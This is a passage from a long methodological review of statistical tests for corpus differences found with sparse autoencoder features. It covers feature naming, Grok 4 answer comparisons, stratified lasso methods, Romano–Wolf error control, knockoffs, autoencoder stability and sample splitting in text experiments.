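Suppose speeches that activate a feature are 30 percentage points more likely to be by Republicans, the name has a precision and recall of 0.9, and q is 0.95. The right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so speeches that fit the name must be between 19 and 41 points more likely to be by Republicans. If precision drops to 0.7, the right-hand side rises to 0.32, which is larger than the 30-point difference, so the name might have no connection with party.

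Real names are often closer to the second case. Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews and checked them on 100 texts that activated the feature strongly and 100 that activated it weakly. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best of the ten names and 0.53 for the worst. Since the lower of precision and recall can't exceed F1, an F1 of 0.79 makes the limit at least 0.21. Of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines, 14 had separation scores below 0.21, so the guarantee is too loose to replace a fresh test of the sentence.

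The choice of name had a large effect on the results. For the same 20 features, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in held-out star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which alone explained 10% of the variation. The worst name, which was about the restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%, and its correlation with the rating was not significant. An analyst who tested only the feature could have reported either name with the same p-value.

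Names go wrong partly because the language model is given so few texts. If these are the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the name is often too narrow. In the Wikipedia data, a feature for European leaders could be named "articles about Napoleon". For smaller datasets, Movva and colleagues sampled texts from a wider range of activations, but they note that how specific a name should be depends on what the analyst needs. Choosing the best of three names also helped, raising F1 by 0.04 compared with using the first, and going from three to five added only another 0.01. This made little difference for the speeches, where using the first name for every feature gave 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15.

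Scoring the sentence afresh also helps because features don't detect the concepts they are named after very well. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's own representations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Once a concept has a name, an analyst can measure it more accurately by other means.

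Some methods apply their statistical guarantees to the features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes formal tests for many autoencoder features at once, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the FDR with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that have no connection with the label. Such guarantees do not automatically extend to the names given to the features.

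### What sets Grok 4 apart

Jiang and colleagues applied a similar approach to answers from AI models, using a much larger autoencoder that others had already trained on chatbot conversations. They gave 1,000 prompts to xAI's Grok 4 and nine other leading models. They ran the answers through a Llama model and used the autoencoder to record which of its 65,536 features each answer activated at least once. For each feature, they took the share of Grok 4's answers that activated it and subtracted the highest share among the other nine models. They kept the 200 features with the largest gaps, ignoring any gap below three percentage points, and had a language model relabel them and condense them into at most ten hypotheses.

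In an earlier blog post about the project, first authors Nick and Lily note that 537 features originally had the label "Offensive request from the user". An analyst who counted labels could mistake one difference for hundreds. The post also describes a feature labelled "black holes" that simply responded to the word "black".

Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each hypothesis was true of each answer. By its judgments, Grok 4 offered further help and asked for more context more often than any other model, leading the runner-up, GPT-5, by 46 percentage points on both. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok 4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket, answered several possible versions of the question and asked for clarification.

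Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found a gap of more than one percentage point. They describe no significance test or correction for multiple comparisons, and the judge scored the same answers that the search had used. These weaknesses hardly matter for the main findings about Grok 4. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of a gap is at most 2.2 points, so even a Bonferroni correction for all 65,536 features would require a gap of only about 11 points if the answers are independent.

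The smallest differences are much less reliable. Suppose two models each show some behaviour in 10% of their answers, independently. In a sample of 1,000 answers from each, the first model will lead by more than one point about 23% of the time. Two of the valid differences between LLaVA-NeXT, a model that can process images, and Vicuna, the text model it was built from, were gaps of 1.3 and 1.4 points. The comparisons with nine models are stricter because the target has to beat the highest of the nine. In the same example, it would do so by more than one point only about 1.4% of the time. But searching for hypotheses in the same answers used to test them raises the risk of a false difference. Testing the final hypotheses on answers to new prompts would have avoided this added risk.

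One result for LLaVA-NeXT also shows how much the measured gap can depend on how a difference is described. The model sometimes inserted odd remarks about "everybody" or "nobody", such as "nobody likes a dirty talker" after refusing a sexual request. Jiang and colleagues summarise this in one place as nonsensical artifacts, with a gap of 8.6 points. Their full list of hypotheses instead lists appeals to common knowledge, with a gap of 15.9 points. Both descriptions presumably refer to the same quirk, but the second also applies to many sensible answers, so the two gaps measure different things.

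### National parks and party

Jiang and colleagues could give every model the same prompts, but comparisons of speeches lack this control because Democrats and Republicans represent different places. Xu and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Matt Taddy, who found that language about national parks predicts a politician's party. This is because politicians talk about the parks in their own states and public land is unevenly distributed across the states, not because national parks are an inherently partisan issue.

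Suppose that, in both parties, 20% of speeches by politicians from western states mention national parks, compared with 2% of speeches by politicians from other states. Suppose also that party A has more seats in the west.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Western states | 140 of 700 speeches (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Other states | 6 of 300 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All states | 146 of 1,000 (14.6%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |

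The overall gap of 7.2 points has a p-value of about 0.0000003, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 features. It would also reappear in held-out speeches, since they come from the same states, and human raters would confirm that the speeches mention parks. Party A does talk about parks more, so this isn't a false discovery. But a reader will probably take it as evidence of what the party cares about, even though a comparison within each region shows no difference.

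Several of the significant hypotheses about speeches in Movva and colleagues' study have a similar problem. The strongest predictor of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", followed by mentions of committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Republicans controlled both chambers from 2005 to 2007, and the majority party runs the daily business of Congress. These findings probably reflect which party was in control, and some might reverse under a Democratic majority.

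### Comparing like with like

Xu and colleagues address this problem with conditional hypothesis generation. The analyst names a covariate, such as the speaker's state or the date, that divides the texts into groups called strata. The system then looks for differences between the two corpora within each stratum. HypotheSAEs is easy to adapt to this method because its features are fixed before selection starts, so only the lasso has to change.

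One difficulty is stratum imbalance. An analyst may want to know how two corpora differ on social policy when few of the texts are about it. Differences in those texts then have little effect on the overall fit, so the lasso selects differences from larger strata instead.

The other difficulty is sign reversal, in which a difference has opposite directions in different strata. Suppose that politicians criticise the government more when the other party holds the presidency:

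| | Republican speeches that criticise the government | Democratic speeches that criticise the government |
|---|---|---|
| Republican president | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Democratic president | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Both periods | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The parties differ by 20 points in each period but not overall, so an ordinary comparison would miss the gap. If the periods were unequal, with 80% of each party's speeches coming from years with a Republican president, the totals would be 26% for Democrats and 14% for Republicans. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that Democrats are more critical of government in general.

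Xu and colleagues propose a separate method for each difficulty. Their method for imbalance subtracts the stratum's average from each feature and from the label. In the parks example, 70% of western speeches are by party A. If party A's speeches are labeled 1 and party B's 0, the adjusted labels in the west are 0.3 and −0.7. After the same adjustment to mentions of parks, the regional difference disappears, and the lasso finds no connection with party. The method also weights each text in inverse proportion to the size of its stratum, so that small strata count as much as large ones. The method works only if a difference has the same direction in every stratum.

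The method for sign reversal keeps the original features and adds new ones, formed by multiplying each feature by the covariate. If the covariate is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 otherwise, the regression can give criticism of the government a different weight under Democratic presidents than at other times. However, the number of features grows quickly, and the new features are active in very few texts, so their weights are unreliable.

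Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from Congress with known topics. In the imbalance test, a language model given examples did worse than a random baseline as the social policy topics became rarer. In the sign-reversal test, they assigned five subtopics to corpus A and five to corpus B for bills from before 2011, then swapped the assignments for later bills. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs. The "ideal examples" came from the exact groups that differed, so their scores show roughly how well the naming step can do.

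| Method | Social policy topics at equal weight | Social policy topics at weight 0.2 | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal examples | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Averages subtracted, strata reweighted | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Features multiplied by the covariate | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Random examples | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Each method worked well on the problem it was designed for, but did no better than the ordinary lasso on the other. Before choosing between them, an analyst therefore needs to inspect the strata or have some idea of whether a difference could change direction. The ordinary lasso did no better than random examples when the topics were rare or the difference reversed. Telling a language model each text's covariate was not enough in the sign-reversal test either, where it scored 0.33.

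The evidence from real data is weaker. Xu and colleagues compared the ordinary lasso with the reweighted method on the speeches from Congress and on transcripts of maths lessons, labelled by how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Each method produced ten hypotheses per dataset, most of which had a close match in the other method's list. Two experts per dataset rated those without one for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The reweighted method's hypotheses averaged 3.1 and the ordinary lasso's 2.5, but each average comes from only ten ratings of five hypotheses.

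A helpful hypothesis need not be true, and Xu and colleagues report no significance tests for individual hypotheses. They do report how often each hypothesis applied to each group, and some of the gaps are tiny. The reweighted method linked long discussions of units of weight, such as grams and pounds, to good maths lessons, but these discussions were 0.6 points more common in the lessons with low ratings. The ordinary lasso's hypothesis about progress towards democracy in Iraq had a gap of 0.1 points between the parties. Both methods take other features into account when selecting a feature, so a small overall gap doesn't prove that the selection was a mistake, but an analyst should test either hypothesis further before reporting it as a difference.

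The covariate also has to suit the question. For the speeches, Xu and colleagues used a language model to separate substantive policy discussion from pure procedure, hoping to avoid findings like "I ask unanimous consent". The reweighted method still reported that Republicans made more of these requests. A comparison within strata should find this difference if Republicans also make more of the requests among the procedural speeches. An analyst who only cares about policy would do better to exclude the procedural speeches.

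For national parks, the right covariate is the speaker's state. Comparing politicians within a state would remove the effect of where the land is, but it would also discard some of the data. North Dakota had no Republican members of Congress from 2005 to 2007, so its speeches can't be used to compare the parties within the state. Finer divisions, such as state and year combined, leave more strata with few speeches or only one party. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify which covariates matter or adjust for those that nobody recorded.

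## Testing thousands of text features at once on the full dataset

HypotheSAEs has to hold back some texts because it finds its 20 hypotheses by searching the others. An analyst who fixes the list of features before looking at the data can test all of them on the same texts, as long as the test allows for their number. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, proposes a method of this kind for economists, who often want to know how an experiment changed what people write. In its revised form of November 2026, the method has four steps:

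1. A language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder reads each text. A feature counts as present if it activates on any token, and otherwise as absent, so each text becomes a list of about 10,000 yes-or-no answers.
2. The analyst drops the features that never occur in the dataset. For each of the others, the analyst calculates how much more often it occurs in one group than in the other, and divides this difference by its standard error.
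3. A resampling procedure sets one threshold for all these statistics, and the analyst reports every feature that exceeds it.
4. A language model names the reported features, and a second model checks the names on texts set aside for the purpose.

### Why the list has to come first

HypotheSAEs may select a feature for testing only because of a chance difference between the corpora. Carlson's method uses an autoencoder that other people trained on other texts, and it tests every feature that occurs. Because it doesn't select features for looking different, the only remaining problem is the number of tests.

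Testing thousands of features on the full dataset requires only slightly larger differences than splitting the data does. Suppose an analyst tests 5,000 features on all the texts with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level. A difference must then be at least 4.4 standard errors to count as significant. If the analyst instead searches half of the texts for 20 promising features and tests those on the other half, the threshold falls to 3.0 standard errors. But standard errors are 1.4 times as large with half the texts, so a difference must still be about 4.3 of the original standard errors. The feature must also stand out in the first half to be tested at all.

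However, the analyst can only discover differences that the ready-made features capture. The revised version also still requires some splitting, since it sets aside 10–20% of the texts to check the names.

### Allowing a few false discoveries

With thousands of features, keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% means missing many real differences. Carlson therefore controls the k-family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making k or more false discoveries. The ordinary family-wise error rate is the case where k is 1. If k is 5 and the level is 5%, the analyst can be 95% confident that the list contains at most four false discoveries.

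In the earlier example of 1,000 features, of which 50 really differ, a larger k lets the analyst find more of the real differences. If the tests are independent, k = 1 requires p-values below about 0.00005, and the analyst finds about five of the 50. With k = 5, the threshold rises to about 0.002, at which chance alone would produce five or more false findings in 1,000 tests only 5% of the time. The analyst then finds about 19 real differences, along with about two false ones on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 14 real differences, with fewer than one false finding on average.

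Four false discoveries matter little in a list of 200 but a great deal in a list of six. An analyst who cares about the share of false discoveries can instead control the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that this share is above some limit, such as 10%. This limits the chance that the analyst's own list has too high a share, whereas controlling the FDR limits only the average share across repeated analyses.

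A list with a guarantee for k can be converted into one with a guarantee for the share. If the list has R discoveries and the limit on the false share is γ, the analyst can add the next q features in order of significance, where q is

(γR − (k − 1)) / (1 − γ), rounded down

In one of Carlson's reanalyses, R is 162 and k is 5, so a limit of 10% gives a q of 13. If all 13 additions were false, the list of 175 would have at most 17 false discoveries, or 9.7%, including the four already permitted. But if R is only 17, the four permitted errors are already 24% of the list, and the rule is to report nothing. Keeping the share below 10% with 95% confidence guarantees only an FDR below 14.5%, because the whole list could be false in the remaining 5% of cases.

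### The Romano–Wolf procedure

The threshold in the third step comes from a procedure that Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published in 2007. It estimates from the data how large the statistics get by chance:

1. For each text and each feature, calculate how far the text's contribution to the difference between the groups departs from the average contribution. This removes any real difference.
2. Draw one random number for each text from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply all of that text's departures by it, then add up the results over the texts and divide by the standard error. This gives a simulated statistic for every feature.
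3. Ignoring signs, note the k-th largest simulated statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The threshold is the value that the k-th largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
5. Report every feature whose real statistic exceeds the threshold. If there are fewer than k, stop.
6. Otherwise, calculate a new threshold without the reported features, except that k − 1 of them go back in because that many may be false. Try every possible choice of these k − 1 and use the highest threshold that results. Report any further features that exceed it, and repeat this step until there are none.

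The first threshold works because k features with no real difference can pass only if the k-th largest of their statistics exceeds it. The last step finds more differences because the threshold falls when fewer features are left to produce an extreme value by chance. This step can be slow because, with 100 reported features and k = 5, there are about 3.9 million ways to choose the four that go back in. Romano and Wolf therefore also offer a shortcut that puts back only the four weakest, which is valid if the real differences are clearly larger than chance ones.

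A permutation test similarly measures chance by shuffling labels. Carlson extends the theory behind the random-number version to regression coefficients, so an analyst can adjust for other characteristics of the people who wrote the texts.

The procedure keeps more power than Bonferroni because it uses a single random number per text for all features. The statistics of features that occur in the same texts are then correlated in the simulations, as they are in the data. Suppose the 1,000 features are ten identical copies of each of 100 features. Bonferroni still corrects for 1,000 tests and requires 4.1 standard errors. Romano–Wolf requires only 3.5, because the largest simulated statistic is the largest of just 100 distinct values. In the example with 50 real differences, the lower threshold raises the power from about 10% to 25%.

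Duplicate features make a larger k less useful, however. If every feature comes in ten copies, the fifth-largest statistic always equals the largest, so k = 5 gives the same threshold as k = 1. Each copy counts separately toward k, so a single accidental difference can use up all the allowed false discoveries.

### Small samples

Romano and Wolf proved their results for a fixed number of features and a growing number of texts. Carlson proves that the procedure still works when there are far more features than texts, but only as the dataset becomes very large and only if k stays small. With n texts and p features, the theory behind the proof requires

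k⁸ B² (log pn)⁵ / n

to approach zero, where B is at least 1 and reflects how extreme the data can be. In the first experiment that Carlson reanalyses, n is 758 and p is 5,420. Leaving out k and B, the expression is already about 1,100, and for k = 5 the factor k⁸ is about 390,000. A condition of this kind describes a limit and gives no error rate for a particular sample, so the proof offers little reassurance about datasets of this size.

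Simulations are better evidence here. Carlson repeatedly drew responses from that experiment and gave them random group labels, so every discovery was false. In 2,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, the error rate exceeded its limit only for k = 1 in the smallest samples, of 150 texts. Otherwise it was below the limit, probably because many features are very rare and their statistics reach extreme values less often than the normal distribution predicts.

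### Three economics studies reanalysed

Carlson applied the method to experiments from three published studies, one of which supplied two datasets. The level was 5% throughout. A dash means the paper gives no Bonferroni count.

| Experiment | Texts | Features | Discoveries, k = 5 | Discoveries, k = 1 | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: reading an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 162 | 106 | 97 |
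| Inflation: reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasons for opposing police cuts | 879 | 4,697 | 15 | 5 | – |
| Work emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 128 | 46 | – |

Most of the extra discoveries come from the larger k. In the first experiment, accounting for correlations added nine discoveries to Bonferroni's 97, and allowing four errors added another 56. In the second experiment, Romano–Wolf with k = 1 made no more discoveries than Bonferroni.

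For the first experiment, Peter Andre and colleagues had shown some people a text that blamed the inflation of 2021–2022 on pent-up demand after the pandemic. A day later, they asked participants to explain the inflation in their own words and hand-coded the answers for 16 factors. Readers of the text mentioned pent-up demand 37.8 percentage points more often than the control group, and the energy crisis 7.9 points less often.

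Carlson's method recovered the first result. A feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" increased by nearly as much as the hand-coded factor. The second result was different. No feature specifically about energy declined, but several about the war in Ukraine and other countries did. The text may have shifted people's attention from international causes to domestic ones.

Two other features that increased were "words expressing greed, excess desire, or entitlement" and phrases about Biden taking office. Carlson suggests that the text reinforced explanations people already believed, an effect that the hand coding had missed. But pent-up demand is a kind of excess desire, so the first feature may partly reflect people repeating what they had read.

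In the second experiment, participants read either a news article about inflation or one about tourist attractions in Miami. With k = 1, none of the three discoveries was interesting (one was the word "a" or "an" before "result"). With k = 5, there were 17 discoveries, including supply and demand, which the original study also found, and a new finding about worker shortages.

In their study of police cuts, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told participants that another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. In one version, the person had joined after reading an article with evidence for the campaign, and in the other, before reading it. Participants then explained why they thought the person had joined. Bursztyn and colleagues ranked phrases by their chi-squared scores and found more mentions of the article in the first version. All five discoveries with k = 1 match this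 result, with differences of 9 to 15 percentage points.

The more interesting findings appeared only with k = 5. Participants in the first version referred to academic credentials nearly 10 points more often and to being persuaded about 7 points more often. Bursztyn and colleagues had run separate experiments on both topics. But the guarantee with k = 5 permits four errors. If the five discoveries with k = 1 are all real, any errors must be among the other ten, so as many as 40% of the additional findings could be false. Carlson suggests noting the value of k at which each discovery first appears, so that readers can see which are less certain. Even if the difference in credentials is real, it doesn't prove that credibility changed anyone's judgment, because participants may just have repeated details they had seen.

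Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had found that access to ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at writing tasks and raised the graded quality of their work by 18%. Carlson examined how the writing itself had changed, using company-wide emails by managers and human resources staff. Emails written with access to ChatGPT more often contained "I hope this email finds you well", "we believe" and expressions of understanding and reassurance. They contained fewer exclamation marks and fewer informal uses of words such as "so" and "get". Three of the 128 discoveries were about "I hope this email finds you well", so there were fewer than 128 distinct findings.

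The email results should be read with some caution. The sample of 138 is smaller than the one in which the simulations exceeded the error limit for k = 1, though k = 5 stayed within the limit there. Text length could also have affected the results, because a feature counts as present if it activates anywhere in an email, so a longer email has more chances to contain it. Carlson cut the emails at 1,500 characters, which limits this effect but does not remove it if many emails were shorter. Greater length can't explain why some features became rarer.

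### Checking the names on held-out text

Carlson names each feature by showing Claude Sonnet the ten texts in which the feature activates most strongly, with the relevant tokens marked, and asking for a short phrase. The examples come from the dataset under study because a label written for general internet text may fit survey answers poorly. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, then reads each held-out text and decides whether the phrase applies. The detection score is the share of texts for which this decision matches whether the feature is present. Carlson calls a discovery well interpreted if its score is above 0.75.

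The held-out samples are small. In the first inflation experiment, the held-out 15% of the data is about 134 texts, so a score of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For the emails, the held-out sample is about 35 texts, and the margin is about 14 points.

A larger weakness is that names of rare features score highly even if the names are useless. Suppose a feature occurs in 8% of the texts in one group and 1% in the other, and the groups are of equal size. A name that applies to no text is correct for 95.5% of them, so it easily passes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoid this by scoring names on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so such a name would get 50%. Carlson also defines scores based on precision and recall, either of which would reveal that such a name is useless,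 but follows common practice and reports accuracy.

The error guarantee for a feature doesn't cover its name, even when the score is good, so an analyst with enough held-out texts should also count how often the name applies in each group.

### Synthetic copies as a yardstick

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* tests many features on one dataset in another way. It compares how well the original features and synthetic copies, called knockoffs, predict a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged, so the copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do. The method constructs the copies without using the labels, so they can't contain any information about the label that the originals lack.

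A regression then predicts the label from the originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each feature's score is

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Large negative scores therefore show roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. To keep the FDR at 10%, the analyst selects features with scores of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

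(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.10

The 1 in the numerator means that the analyst must select at least ten features or none.

The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, attached to the small language model Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations reliably requires more texts than features, so the analysis kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. The procedure selected 129 of them, with t at 0.158. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or below, since 12 would have pushed the ratio just over 10%.

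The guarantee is exact only if the analyst knows the distribution of the features. The experiment treats them as normally distributed, which fits poorly because they are zero most of the time and never negative. A copy that takes negative values is easy to tell from its original, so the comparison between them may be biased. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show whether the procedure selects too many features, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

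The other 75% of the features aren't necessarily noise or spurious correlations, although *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* concludes that they are. A feature that really differs can fail because it nearly duplicates another, as in the regression that tested HypotheSAEs, or because its contribution may be too small to detect. Carlson's test addresses the simpler question of whether a feature is more common in one group, which is usually what someone comparing two corpora wants to know. Knockoffs of this kind would also be hard to use on the economics experiments, which had 5 to 40 times as many features as texts.

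The knockoff paper also describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns in the language model. A test of association can't establish that, even with error control. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four models and measured how the models' answers changed. Predictions based on association got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of cases. This failure matters for altering a model's behaviour, but a corpus comparison only needs the feature to describe the texts.

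### Another autoencoder, another list

Carlson argues that the method leaves researchers few choices. They don't decide which concepts to measure, and because the list of features is public, readers would notice if a researcher left some out. But the researcher still chooses the autoencoder, and two autoencoders can produce very different lists.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random numbers that set their starting weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two were sufficiently similar. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared. For the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart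 in the other eight. Some of the unshared features had accurate names, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher whose autoencoder lacks that feature can't directly discover that two corpora differ in it.

Smaller feature lists are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. But 15 features are far too few for an open-ended search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the share of stable features is often below 50% and recommends that researchers report it.

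An autoencoder can also score well on standard measures before its features have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the language model's internal representations almost as well, but in one setting only 2% of their features closely matched the reference, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

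Carlson replies by appealing to universality, the idea that different models learn similar features, which would make the choice of autoencoder less important. Carlson adds that researchers can preregister their choice by announcing it publicly before they analyse the data.

The evidence supports universality only in part. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders do not find a universal set of features, and that larger ones agree less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to universality. It trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared were rarer and had little effect on the model's predictions. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of their names, against 11% for stable features.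 Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's internal representation in every run, but each autoencoder divided it up differently.

Carlson's larger findings probably depend less on the choice of autoencoder. A feature has to occur in a fair number of texts to become significant in a sample of a few hundred, and frequent features tend to be more stable. Several related features also support the main results about demand and about citing an article. A finding that rests on one feature, such as the one about greed, could more easily disappear with another autoencoder.

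The error guarantee holds even for unstable features if the researcher fixes one autoencoder in advance, because each of its features either differs between the groups or doesn't, whether or not another training run would have produced it. The guarantee fails if the researcher tries several autoencoders and reports the most attractive list. With five autoencoders, each tested at the 5% level, the probability that at least one list has k or more false discoveries can be as high as 25%. Preregistering the choice of autoencoder prevents this, but the researcher still won't know what that autoencoder missed.

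Carlson's own reanalyses were exploratory and not preregistered. They also required choosing a layer of the language model, merging features with identical labels and picking a value for k. For a survey by Stefanie Stantcheva about the causes of inflation, Carlson dropped the half of the features that are most common in general text, and acknowledges that such a filter should ideally be preregistered. These choices are much more limited than inventing a coding scheme after reading the answers, but each is a possible forking path.

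An analyst worried about the choice of autoencoder could pool the features of several and test them all together. Many features would be near-copies of one another, so the Romano–Wolf threshold would rise less than it would for the same number of unrelated features. A difference found with several autoencoders would also depend less on a single training run. However, one chance difference could then appear several times and use up the allowance of false discoveries.

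## Splitting the data when the outcome of an experiment is text

Carlson's method requires a list of features fixed before anyone reads the answers. Many researchers would rather not start from a list, because they ask open questions to learn things they hadn't thought of measuring. They read some answers, notice a theme and count how often each group mentions it. To test the theme, they need answers they didn't use to find it, and they usually get these by splitting the data.

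### Measures invented after reading the answers

*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a survey experiment. All participants read about a 28-year-old man who had entered the United States illegally. Some, chosen at random, read that he had served two prison sentences, one of them for a violent crime, while the others read that he had never been in prison. Participants then wrote what the government should do with him and why. To compare the answers, a researcher needs a codebook, a rule that assigns texts to categories such as "deport" or "allow to stay".

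A researcher who writes the codebook after reading all the answers can easily choose categories in which the groups happen to differ. Text can be categorized in so many ways that this can happen unintentionally, and almost any category is easy to justify afterwards.

A p-value describes how the result would vary if the researcher assigned people to the groups again, but a new assignment would produce different answers and perhaps a different codebook. Suppose persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not, while persons 3 and 4 would write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. If the researcher treats persons 1 and 2, the answers cover only morals and immigration, so the codebook has no category for taxes. It has one under the other five ways to treat two of the four people. The average effect on mentions of taxes is therefore undefined,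 because one of the possible assignments gives no measure of them.

Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* makes the same point about experiments in which people react to texts and the researcher looks for the features that caused the reactions. In both cases, the solution is to split the data at random into a training part and a test part, write the codebook using only the training part, and then estimate the effect on the test part without changing the codebook. Egami and colleagues suggest equal halves by default and insist that researchers use the test part only once.

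Because they followed this rule, the researchers had to repeat one version of the immigration experiment. After collecting 1,299 responses, they opened the test half and found that some of their labels were wrong. They had expected three categories (prison, deportation and permission to stay), but the answers contained others. Correcting the labels then would have made the test half part of the search, so they collected new responses from 1,094 people. This time, two team members labelled the topics independently before anyone opened the test half. Participants who had read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

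### Testing for any difference at all

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, start with a question that needs no codebook, which is whether the texts of the two groups differ in any way. Their test works by predicting the group from the text:

1. Divide the texts at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Show a language model the training texts with their groups and the held-out texts without them, and have it guess the group of each held-out text.
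3. Compare its accuracy with that of a trivial rule that always guesses the larger group.
4. Shuffle the true groups of the held-out texts many times, and count how often the same guesses do at least as well. The p-value follows from this count as in the permutation test for word counts.

The test is valid for any model and any number of texts. If the groups don't differ, the true labels are one random arrangement among many, and the model's guesses are no more likely to fit them than any other arrangement. The model must not have had access to the true groups of the held-out texts, even during its original training, which can be hard to guarantee for a published experiment.

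Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for testing thousands of features. But a significant result doesn't reveal what the difference is, and the difference may be of no interest. In a trial of a job-training programme, a model could identify the participants because they mention attending the programme.

### From proposed themes to tested ones

Next, a language model reads the training texts, labelled by group, and proposes a few themes, each with a scale such as 0 to 3. The researcher can then drop, reword or add themes, as long as they haven't seen any held-out data. In the job-training trial, they could drop a theme about having attended the programme. An expert scores the held-out texts on the remaining themes without knowing the groups, and the researcher compares the groups' average scores.

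Modarressi and colleagues want a person to do the scoring because a model may misjudge the theme. If the model counts every vehicle as a car, a real difference in how often people mention boats will look like a difference in cars. Testing on held-out texts doesn't reveal this error, as with D5's verifier.

Human scoring is expensive, but people can score a random sample and use it to correct the model's scores for all the held-out texts:

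corrected gap = (gap in the model's scores over all held-out texts) − (gap in the model's errors over the texts that people also scored)

An error here is the model's score minus the human score. Suppose 30% of the texts in each of two corpora mention a topic, and the model wrongly accepts a further 5% of the texts in one corpus and 3% in the other. With 8,500 held-out texts per corpus, the model's scores show a false gap of 2 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.006. If people score 500 texts from each corpus, the correction removes the false gap on average and leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. The human scores alone would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so matching the corrected estimate's precision without the model would take more than four times as many human ratings.

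The last stage measures how much of the difference between the groups the themes capture. A regression predicts the group from the theme scores alone, and the researcher calculates

completeness = (accuracy from themes − trivial accuracy) / (accuracy from full texts − trivial accuracy)

### Two hundred economics abstracts

Modarressi and colleagues demonstrated the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which they split in half. The groups did not come from an experiment, because a team member had sorted the abstracts by whether they matched that person's research interests (group A) or not (group B). The language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, might have been trained on the abstracts but could not have been trained on this grouping.

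Gemini guessed the groups of the 100 held-out abstracts with 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing B. The published scores imply that it put 25 abstracts in group A and that 20 of them belonged there. With random labels, about seven of the 25 would be correct. Gemini's guesses were less accurate against each of 10,000 random shuffles of the labels than against the true labels.

Gemini then proposed five themes from the training half, and a different team member scored the held-out abstracts. The p-values below are two-sided and were calculated from the published standard errors.

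| Theme (scale 0–3) | Human scores, A and B | p-value, human scores | Gemini's scores, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects | 1.45 and 0.24 | below 0.00001 | 1.97 and 0.44 |
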